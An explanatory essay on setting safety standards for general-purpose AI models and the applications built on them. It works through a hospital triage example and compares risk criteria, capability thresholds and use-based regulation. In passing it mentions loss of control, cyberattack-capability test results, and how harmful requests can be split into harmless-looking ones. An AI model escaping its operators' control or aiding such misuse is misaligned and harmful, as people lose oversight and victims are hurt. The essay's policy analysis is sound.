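# Setting safety standards for general-purpose AI models and the applications built on them

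## The model, the application and what a safety standard does

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a requirement that an AI product, or the company that makes it, has to meet. Most AI products come from at least two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, which can draft text, answer questions, write code and do many other tasks. Lawyers and researchers also call this a foundation model or a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. Another company adapts the model for a particular job, such as sorting hospital patients or assessing loan applicants, and sells the result as an application. A standard can apply to either layer, the model or the application. Much of the debate over AI safety standards is about which layer they should apply to and how demanding they should be.

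The two companies have different names in different papers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) calls them the generalist and the domain specialist, while *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls them upstream and downstream developers. Model developer and application developer are plainer names for roughly the same roles. The organisation that uses the application, such as a hospital, is the deployer.

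### A triage assistant from training to the hospital

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, can go wrong in two ways. Overtriage uses scarce beds and staff on people who could have waited, while undertriage leaves someone with a stroke in the waiting room. People make both errors too. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of language models in emergency departments, notes that human triage varies between decision-makers and gets worse when arrivals overwhelm the staff.

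Suppose a company sells hospitals an assistant that reads a patient's account of their symptoms and proposes a level of urgency, which a nurse then confirms or changes. In this invented example, one hospital sees 50,000 patients a year, of whom 2,000 are emergencies. The assistant proposes a non-urgent label for 200 of the emergencies. Nurses correct 160 of these errors, so the other 40 patients each year wait as non-urgent cases. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes a real system of this type, Sentinel, a language-model agent that already triages remotely monitored patients in live care.

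The assistant starts with a model developer, which probably does not have a hospital in mind. The developer picks the training data and methods. It tests the finished model for general dangers, adds safeguards (such as training the model to refuse requests for advice on chemical weapons) and writes the documentation its customers will rely on. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* covers all of these steps. It is a voluntary code from Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. The developer also decides how to release the model. It can offer access through a service it controls, or publish the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Partnership on AI points out that once the weights are published, the developer has in effect no way to shut down what others build with them. The guidance leaves application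 developers to check the risks of particular uses.

The application developer then has to turn a model that can discuss almost anything into one that sorts patients. It may fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps nurses' past decisions, or leave the model unchanged and write software around it. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for telephone triage. Its language model picks the right nursing guideline and works through the guideline's questions instead of judging urgency directly. Accuracy was 0.95, against 0.47 for a model without the guideline. On one subset of cases, the simpler set-ups had overtriage rates of up to 0.50, while ALLMTS never went above 0.02. The developers tested their own product, but the gap is wide and comes entirely from work at the application layer.

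The choice of model matters as well. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven general-purpose models on 39,375 cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, and compared their answers with the urgency levels that emergency physicians had assigned. The two best models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the physicians in 61.7% of cases. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.47. GPT-5 Instant did badly on every measure. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, so the scores matter less than the finding that an application developer's choice of supplier made a large difference on identical patients.

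The application developer also decides how to validate the assistant clinically, which outputs a person must review, and how to monitor the product after sale. Choosing which outputs to review is the hard decision, because review takes staff time. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) recommends human review of every urgent or emergency label. It suggests that when models agree a patient can manage at home, future systems might accept the label automatically, subject to audit. That would save a good deal of work, but it would also remove the nurse from the cases where undertriage occurs, because an undertriaged emergency is by definition one with a low-urgency label.

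The hospital makes decisions of its own, such as how many nurses check the assistant's proposals and how long they have for each. But hospitals and doctors do not want to be responsible for safety. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that provider groups were lobbying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, to make technology companies responsible. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

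Sometimes one company both trains the model and builds the application, but this evidently does not guarantee that the application is safe. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and in January 2026 launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on health matters, including how urgently to seek care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports on an independent test of the service by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine. The service handled textbook emergencies correctly but advised less urgent care than was needed in more than half of true emergencies.

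### What each company cannot see

A model developer cannot foresee every use of its model. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of a restaurant that uses a model for the low-risk task of taking orders and passing them to the kitchen. The restaurant then lets the same model, unchanged, answer customers' questions about allergens, and a wrong answer could kill someone. Coglianese and Crum grant that developers can observe a broad range of likely uses, and might even forecast some with AI, but they think it is impossible to foresee them all.

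An application developer has the opposite problem. It knows its patients and hospitals, but it did not train the model and may have little access to it. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that makes software to summarise doctors' notes. The company can validate its product clinically but cannot easily find vulnerabilities inherited from the base model. The triage assistant could easily have such a vulnerability. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared language models with physician experts and found that even strong models changed their triage recommendations when the patient's text varied in clinically irrelevant ways. An application developer that tested only on tidy, well-spelled notes would have no reason to suspect this.

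The model may also change after the hospital has bought the assistant. An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 raises this problem for devices that use another company's model, where the model developer may start a change that the device maker then has to deal with (reported in Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Williams and colleagues warn that fine-tuning at the application layer can also weaken the model developer's safeguards, sometimes without anyone intending it.

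Better information would narrow these gaps. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) recommends that model developers tell deployers about intended uses, and that deployers report refinements and actual effects back to the developers. Somebody still has to act on the information, and companies may need a legal reason to share it.

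### Three forms of standard

A **required result** sets a level that the product must reach and lets the company choose how to reach it. Regulators usually call this a performance standard. To use invented numbers, a standard for the triage assistant might be that no more than 1 in 100 emergencies is labelled non-urgent after review. The model might have to refuse at least 99 of 100 requests for help with chemical weapons in a regulator's test. Required results suit narrow products best. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum observe that a regulator could reasonably hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same test as any other brake. They think such standards could also work for a general-purpose model that a company has confined to one well-defined task, such as medical advice. They doubt the standards would work for the model itself, because the regulator would have to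 name every problem in advance and find a way to measure each one.

A **required process** obliges the company to take certain steps. Williams and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and protect them adequately against cyberattack. For applications, the FDA's discussion paper raises two possible requirements: retesting a device periodically against thresholds set in advance, and having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs. Coglianese and Crum favour a broad version, which they call management-based regulation. The company writes a plan for finding and controlling risks, carries it out, and updates it as problems emerge. Auditors check the plan and whether the company follows it. This is looser than a rule dictating how to design or train a model, which they think no regulator could know enough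 to write. The weakness of a required process is that a company can complete every step and still sell an assistant that misses emergencies.

A **required disclosure** is information that a company must publish or hand over for others to judge. Under the EU AI Act, model developers must give documentation to companies that build on their models. At the application layer, a rule could require the hospital's software to tell patients that an AI system is assessing their symptoms, or require its maker to publish how often it misses emergencies. Regulators have little to do under such rules, but readers have to interpret the information themselves. Coglianese and Crum note that technical reports are hard for ordinary consumers to follow, and that companies may tune their products to score well on the published test without reducing the real problem. A hospital's purchasing department might still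 make good use of the figures, but a patient with chest pain will not.

### Who sets standards

Legislatures set broad duties and can cover both models and applications in one statute, as the EU AI Act does. Sector regulators write the detailed rules for their industries. If the triage assistant counts as a medical device in the United States, the FDA regulates it. FDA (2026) announced its discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August and asked for comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper classifies devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. An assistant that sends every proposal to a nurse would rank lower on independence than one that sends patients home by itself, though an error about a stroke is equally serious in both.

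The FDA has less control over the model behind the device. Applied Clinical Trials reported that the agency was seeking views on a voluntary programme in which model developers could file confidential information about their models for the FDA to consult.

Standards bodies write the technical details of what to test, how to test it and what terms to use. Without these details, a statute can be hard to comply with. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024) quoted NTIA's warning that under-developed standards "mean uncertainty for companies seeking compliance" and make audits less useful. ANSI added that participants at its own session on healthcare and finance had complained of missing terminology for their sectors.

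Courts act after someone gets hurt. A judge who decides whether a company took reasonable care also sets a standard, because other companies will adjust to the ruling. When an application is built on a general-purpose model, it may be unclear whom to sue. Coglianese and Crum say the defendant could be the model's developer, the source of its training data, the company that adapted it or the user who misapplied it.

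### How strict, and for whom

Regulators have to decide how strict the standard should be for the model and for the application, and how to bind both companies so that neither leaves the work to the other. How strict each standard should be depends partly on which of several criteria regulators use to judge what is "safe enough".

Laufer and colleagues represent a safety standard with two numbers, (θ<sub>G</sub>, θ<sub>D</sub>). θ<sub>G</sub> is the minimum safety level for the general-purpose model, and θ<sub>D</sub> is the minimum for the application. A value of zero means there is no rule. A regulator chooses whom to regulate by deciding which numbers to set above zero, and how strictly by deciding how high to set them.

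The regulator cannot settle these choices separately, because what it demands of one company changes what it must demand of the other. Suppose the regulator wants the triage assistant to miss at most 20 emergencies a year instead of the invented 40. If the model still produces 200 errors, the nurses must catch 180 of them, up from 160. If the nurses still catch four errors in five, the model may produce only 100. This limit of 100 assumes that nurses catch the same share of errors from a better model, which may be wrong.

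Deciding how strict a standard should be is harder when it binds only one of the two companies. If it binds only the application developer, that developer has to compensate for flaws in a model it cannot properly inspect. If it binds only the model developer, one standard has to cover every use. A standard strict enough for triage would be far too strict for a grammar checker, and loosening it to suit the grammar checker would leave patients exposed. Laufer and colleagues add that regulating only model developers risks giving a "free pass" to companies that profit from dangerous uses, while regulating only application developers may burden small firms most.

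The main views differ on where safety standards should apply and who should set them. Supporters of use-based rules, such as the R Street Institute in *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, want standards that respond to actual harm in a particular context, which in practice means standards for applications. Supporters of model-level rules would start with model developers, who, as Williams and colleagues argue, generally have the resources to reduce risks effectively. Laufer and colleagues favour minimum standards for both models and applications, because in their formal model a weak minimum for the application alone can make the final product less safe than no rule would. Advocates of liability would have courts set the standard case by case, so that regulators would not need to predict what will go wrong.

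## Five ways to decide how safe is safe enough

A safety standard needs a rule for telling acceptable from unacceptable risk, which risk managers call a risk acceptance criterion. Industries with long safety records have tried several. Some criteria set a fixed limit on harm. Others compare the product with whatever it replaces, weigh the cost of precautions against the harm they prevent, call for the best current methods, or require the company to run a process for managing risk. The same product can pass under one criterion and fail under another, and most of the criteria suit an application better than a general-purpose model.

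### A fixed limit on risk

Aviation has the best-known fixed limit. In the United States, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can test an aircraft for billions of hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. The Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) lists backup systems among its principles of fail-safe design and warns that using only one is seldom adequate.

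Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and a risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces these three regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that for UK nuclear plants, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For workers, HSE sets the upper limit at 1 in 1,000.

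Limits like these cover all hazards together, so a company with several hazards must divide the total among them. US space regulators used to do this themselves, with a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million.

The best reason to set a numerical risk limit in advance is that a company cannot change it after seeing its own results. Koessler and colleagues expect that companies would otherwise argue, in hindsight, that whatever risk they found was acceptable. A limit expressed in deaths or dollars also lets a regulator treat very different dangers consistently.

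Choosing the number is harder. Most regulators appear to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues, and the limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the UK limit for transporting dangerous substances is 100,000 times looser than the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The British document on tolerable risk, which the nuclear regulator ONR publishes, defends some variation on the ground that people accept certain hazards more readily than others, but that can hardly explain a factor of 100,000.

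The company must also show that it meets the limit. Suppose the limit for a triage assistant is one serious harm per 100,000 consultations. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300,000 consultations in a row without a serious harm (the rule of thumb is three divided by the limit). At a hospital with 50,000 patients a year, this would take six years, and the model will probably have changed long before then. The company can multiply the small failure probabilities of its safeguards, as aircraft engineers do, only if the safeguards fail independently, and two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake.

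### Comparison with a baseline

A regulator can avoid picking a number by asking whether the new product is at least as safe as something people already accept. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In the United States, many medical devices reach the market after their makers show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, which means that the new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the old one. European transport regulation has a similar principle, GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good".

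Some limits mix the two approaches. As *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes, the US nuclear regulator wants the risk of death from a reactor accident to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face.

The argument for a baseline is strongest where the existing arrangement is bad. If nurses miss many emergencies, a regulator that keeps out an imperfect but better assistant leaves patients worse off. A comparison can also work where nobody knows the right answer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a test on 200 synthetic cases of evaluating companies' bids for a contract. It compared a pair of human evaluators with a pair made up of a human and an AI system. The human and AI pair made inconsistent decisions 0.2 percentage points less often, which the paper presents as evidence that the new arrangement is no worse. That difference is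 close to zero, and two evaluators can agree on a bad decision, so the result is better evidence of consistency than of safety.

For general-purpose models, the usual comparison is **marginal risk**. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea for models with published weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define it as the extent to which these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. If a search engine already turns up the same dangerous instructions, the model adds little. Their method has six steps:

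1. Identify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that these steps include no exact criteria. A developer that completes all six knows how much risk it has added, but still needs a limit to judge whether that is too much. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that companies at least look for "substantial" increases, which it defines as "something greater than detectable". Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark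 attacks.

The main problem with baselines is that they move. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found AI developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each model may be 5% riskier than the last, the tenth successor is 63% riskier than the original, though no single comparison looks alarming. Medical devices can drift in the same way when manufacturers cite a recent device as the equivalent of each new one. Competition makes this worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies may count the risk from their rivals' expected models as part of the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

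### Weighing cost against harm

In 1947 a US appeals court had to decide whether a barge owner was partly to blame for an accident. The barge had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). A precaution is due if

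B < P × L

This is the Hand formula, which courts also use to find negligence. Economists usually apply it to one precaution at a time, comparing the precaution's cost with the expected harm it removes. Stanford GSB (2026) gives the arithmetic in an interview with the economist Charles Jones. The US government generally values a statistical life at $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of one death is worth $100,000. On these figures, a company should spend $80,000 to remove the risk but need not spend $150,000.

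British regulators favour safety when weighing it against cost. Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, a company must take a precaution unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The company must therefore take even a precaution that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents. The approach comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and has spread to nuclear power, shipping and aerospace. Critics complain that it is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

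Both versions direct money to where it prevents the most harm. They also identify cheap precautions that a fixed limit would miss, because a company that already meets the limit has no reason to improve further. But they need estimates of all three quantities. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty, especially when some of the harms are hard to measure. Benefits can also be hard to measure. Maritime regulators estimated how much benefit justifies one expected death by looking at aviation, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect the benefit of a fundamental scientific advance. An old complaint is that the approach is unfair, because the hospital or the software company pays for the precaution while the patient bears the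 risk of going without it.

### The state of the art

Some risk usually remains after a manufacturer has designed out what it can and added protective measures. Under European product safety rules, the manufacturer must then show that its safeguards match the "state of the art" and that the product's benefits outweigh the remaining risk (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*). The state of the art means, roughly, the best methods that experts in the field currently accept.

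This test becomes stricter as technology improves, without the legislature having to amend it. In a mature field it can also be very precise. Pouget and Zuhdi describe an EU specification for diagnostic tests for HIV and SARS-CoV-2. It tells manufacturers how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should administer a test, what to record and what scores the test must reach.

AI had nothing comparable when they wrote. The European Commission's research body had assessed eight promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of every one as middling or poor. The main international standard on software for safety functions recommended against using AI in safety-critical systems because engineers cannot verify its components one by one. Standards bodies have since been working to fill the gap, but a triage company that wants to follow the state of the art still has to decide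 for itself which of the many published methods qualify.

A deeper weakness is that an entire industry can be careless. Hand faced this problem in a 1932 case about tugboats that missed a storm warning because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but he held that a whole trade can lag in adopting available devices. A state-of-the-art rule avoids the problem only if "the art" means the best available methods rather than the customary ones.

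### A required process

Coglianese and Crum argue for dropping the fixed result for general-purpose models, which they compare to a Swiss army knife. A regulator can describe a good surgical scalpel in detail because it knows what surgeons do with one. It cannot do that for a tool with countless uses, and different uses cause different problems. The same model may invent court cases when used for legal work and contribute to teenagers harming themselves when used on social media.

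Besides required results, they rule out detailed instructions for building a model, since developers use different designs and data and cannot produce exactly the same model twice even when they try. They also rule out liability, because it comes only after the harm. They favour management-based regulation, which relies on the company's own knowledge, because the company is in a much better position than the regulator to learn how people use its product and what goes wrong. The developer would also tell users about known faults and collect their reports, and regulators could order an emergency audit after learning of a dangerous defect. Coglianese and Crum call this approach "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped" for the variety of problems that general-purpose models create.

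The argument about knowledge is convincing, but motive is a harder question. Coglianese and Crum concede that companies need the right incentives and that their efforts may slacken when regulators stop paying attention. Even with a required process, a developer that finds a risk still needs one of the other four yardsticks to decide whether the risk is small enough to accept. Pouget and Zuhdi found this gap in the main risk management standards, which require companies to set their own criteria for acceptable risk but include no meaningful guidance on how to do it. In effect, the auditor checks that the company used the yardstick it chose for itself.

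### Five verdicts on one triage assistant

At the invented hospital, the assistant and the nurses together miss 40 emergencies a year among 50,000 patients. The other figures used here to apply the yardsticks are also invented. If each patient counts as one consultation, and 1 in 20 missed emergencies ends in death or lasting injury because of the wait, that makes 2 serious harms a year, or 4 per 100,000 consultations. Before the hospital bought the assistant, its nurses missed 60 emergencies a year. The best rival products, which use a second model to check every non-urgent label, miss 30.

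The hospital could also have a second nurse check every non-urgent label for $800,000 a year, which would cut the misses from 40 to 20. Having an emergency doctor then check the same labels would add $3 million a year and cut the misses to 10. Each serious harm costs $2 million on average.

| Yardstick | Test for the assistant | Misses allowed per year | Verdict at 40 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | At most 1 serious harm per 100,000 consultations | 10 | Fails |
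| Baseline | No worse than the nurses alone | 60 | Passes |
| Cost against harm | Every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents | 20 | Fails until the hospital adds the second nurse |
| State of the art | As good as the best rivals | 30 | Fails until the company adds a second model |
| Required process | A sound, audited plan for finding and correcting errors | No number | Passes if the plan is sound |

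The Hand formula stops at 20 because the second nurse costs less than the harm prevented, while the doctor costs more. The nurse costs $800,000 and prevents 20 misses, and so one serious harm, valued at $2 million. The doctor costs $3 million and prevents another 10 misses, or half a serious harm, valued at $1 million. ALARP might still require the doctor, depending on whether a cost of three times the benefit counts as "grossly" disproportionate, which is the vagueness its critics dislike. The fixed limit requires both the nurse and the doctor, whatever they cost.

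The baseline verdict depends on whom the assistant is compared with. If the law compared it with careful, competent nurses who have enough time for each patient, and they would miss only 25 emergencies a year, the assistant would fail. The process verdict is also odd, because this company passes while a company with 5 misses and no written plan would fail.

The strictest yardstick, the fixed limit, may also do harm here. If the hospital cannot afford the extra staff, a regulator that enforces the limit will take the assistant away, and the hospital will go back to missing 60 emergencies a year instead of 40. The limit applies to the software but not to the nurses it replaces. A regulator could avoid this by allowing any product that improves on current care and tightening the limit over time, though it would then be using current care as a baseline at the start.

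### The same yardsticks on a general-purpose model

The triage calculation works because the assistant has one job, which can be counted in consultations, and one main error, a missed emergency. People use a general-purpose model to write code, plan holidays and ask about chest pain, so there is no common unit of use to divide the harms by. A regulator could set a limit per year, as nuclear regulators do for each reactor, but would first have to decide which harms count. Koessler and colleagues show, for example, that a limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The regulator would also have to combine very different harms, such as fraud, discrimination and mass death. Ziosi and colleagues report that it is still unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

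Baselines are also hard to find. No careful and competent human does everything a general-purpose model does. Comparing a model with a search engine makes sense for some kinds of misuse, because there are records of crime from before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which starts its estimates from the risk without language models, notes that no such baseline exists for loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own and its operators cannot stop it. All of that risk is new, so the marginal risk equals the total risk.

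The Hand formula is hardest to apply to harms without precedent. In testimony reported by PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell mentioned one economist's estimate of a 25% risk of human extinction from AI, and said he did not know where the figure came from. He thought humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. Under the formula, a 1-in-100-million chance of that loss would justify spending $800 million on prevention, and a 25% chance would justify $20,000 trillion, far more than the world produces in a year. Without past cases to narrow the range, a developer cannot use the formula to decide how much to spend.

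Using the state of the art as the standard works little better, because the few companies that build the most capable models also largely invent the methods for making them safe. A required process is easier to apply to general-purpose models because it does not depend on a list of harms. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* similarly considers HSE's three regions applicable even when the risk cannot be quantified. That may be true, but without numbers the boundaries between the regions are a matter of opinion, and the developer will usually be the first to decide where they lie.

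### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A developer that cannot count harms can still test what its model is able to do. Koessler and colleagues therefore distinguish two sorts of limit. A **risk threshold** is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a regulator could forbid any release that raises the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A **capability threshold** is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. (Some laws also use the amount of computing that went into training, which Koessler and colleagues regard as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.)

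A model can exceed a limit on capability while staying within a limit on risk, or the reverse. A highly capable model may do little damage if only a few vetted customers can use it, and a weaker model with published weights may do more. People care about risk, but capability is much easier to measure. Estimating risk requires knowing how many people want to launch an attack, how skilled they are and how well society would cope. Companies know how customers use their models, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers, so neither has all the information.

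Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The first step is to decide how much harm is acceptable. The next is to map the ways a model could cause that harm and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the developer mainly relies on when deciding whether to release a model. Risk estimates should inform these decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. Exceeding a risk threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the risk thresholds, because how much danger the public should bear is a political choice.

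One objection is that a company will produce whatever estimate keeps it under the limit. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack so that no one assessor controls the total. Ziosi and colleagues object that companies often set capability thresholds without tying them to a specific way people get hurt, which makes it difficult to say whether a safeguard is strong enough. Some harms, such as discrimination, may not appear in a capability test.

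### Numbers proposed in 2025 and 2026

Companies have mostly published capability thresholds without the numbers behind them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds the thresholds largely qualitative and argues that phrases like "meaningful uplift" to weapon makers are too loose to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it expresses its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

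Researchers have started to supply figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines six levels of harm, from $10 million in damage to $400 trillion, with equivalents in deaths and lost jobs. To use the scale as a limit, a developer would still need an acceptable probability for each level. Russell similarly told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits the expected harm from each component of an AI system. Its definition of risk includes deployment conditions as well as the model, so the same model could meet the limit in one product and exceed it in another. Converting a limit on an application into a requirement for its model takes further steps.

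The most detailed proposal comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They want a common floor for all companies, which any company could exceed. For deliberate misuse they calculate the expected harm of each type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm per success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. Take some invented figures. Without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $500,000, for a total of $10 million. With AI they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, for a total of $22.5 million. AI has added $12.5 million. The calculation then adjusts for access. If vetting customers reduces exposure to a tenth of what public access would allow, the added harm falls to $1.25 million.

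Their central assumptions imply that, for real cyberattacks, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They took the $1 billion figure from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident, not a yearly total, so the comparison is loose. They also chose most of the inputs themselves, which they describe as illustrative.

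Perhaps for this reason, the floor Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on the dollar figures. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network under fixed test conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 10 attempts in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is still enough. A minimum success rate would solve the problem, but they avoided one because companies could dispute the exact value. Developers have since released stronger models, so this floor probably applies to every new frontier model anyway. The proposal has higher levels for models that find new vulnerabilities or break into well-defended targets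 on their own.

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons. For AI that speeds up AI research, they abandoned expected harm. They proposed watching instead for a model that breaks the past trend in the rate of progress, which is a baseline test against past progress.

Fixed limits may still be useful at the model layer if regulators choose the harms carefully. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds for model developers are especially warranted where a single event could cause large-scale harm and there is no application developer to hold accountable, as when a user gets help with a biological weapon directly from a chatbot. A missed stroke at the hospital is a different case, because the company that built the triage assistant knows what the product is for and can count its errors.

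## The view that standards belong on each use of AI

Supporters of use-based standards argue that standards should apply to the product, not the model inside it, because most AI products, like the triage assistant, have a known purpose. The medical regulator would decide how safe triage software has to be, and the banking regulator would do the same for loan software. A company that used the same model to plan recipes would have to do little more than obey ordinary consumer law.

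### Why harm depends on the use

The best-known version of the argument comes from two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, it only makes sense to ask whether a model is safe in a particular setting. Their main example is a phishing email, which is an ordinary email, perhaps about an urgent deadline, with a link in it. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

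Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can misuse a model through requests that look harmless. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask ordinary questions about biology, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

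Some of this is out of date, because assistants now often work inside a user's email account and files and so have more context than the models of 2024 did. But an attacker still decides what to show the model, and can leave out the part that would reveal the plan.

The essay supports application standards less than its title suggests. Criminals do not buy phishing applications from companies that a regulator could inspect. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly propose defences such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, which is a duty on the company running the model. They exclude bad medical advice from their argument, writing that "to understand these harms, studying models makes sense".

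For accidents, a better argument is that an application developer can make a model's faults harmless. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of an app that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", whatever model is inside it. In a more serious case, the developers of the telephone triage system ALLMTS doubled a model's accuracy by making it follow a nursing guideline. A test of the model alone would not have shown this improvement.

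*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it takes skill to tell which. The two sides disagree less than the two titles imply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children whatever the context, and they see some value in training models to be safer.

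### Who wants use-based rules

Britain adopted this approach in a 2023 white paper. The government gave existing regulators five principles, including safety and fairness, to apply in their own fields, rather than creating an AI regulator. It said, for example, that a chatbot that sorts customer service requests for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps with medical diagnosis. A year later the government acknowledged that general-purpose systems may not fit within any one regulator's remit.

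IBM told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that Congress should regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed a bill on the largest models, complaining that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions". A year later he signed a narrower law on the developers of such models, so he evidently did not think use-based rules were enough.

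The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which a manufacturer can put into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Holding every motor to the standard of a dialysis machine would be odd. But motors must meet their own safety standards, such as those for overheating and electric shock, so supporters of model-level rules could use the same comparison.

The practical case for sector regulators is probably stronger than the analogies. A medical regulator already employs people who can interpret a clinical trial and who understand how a delayed stroke diagnosis harms a patient, and it can order a product off the market. A new AI agency would have to acquire this expertise for medicine, lending, aviation and every other sector at once. The strength of this argument depends on what sector regulators do in practice, and the FDA is the most developed example.

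### How the FDA decides what to regulate

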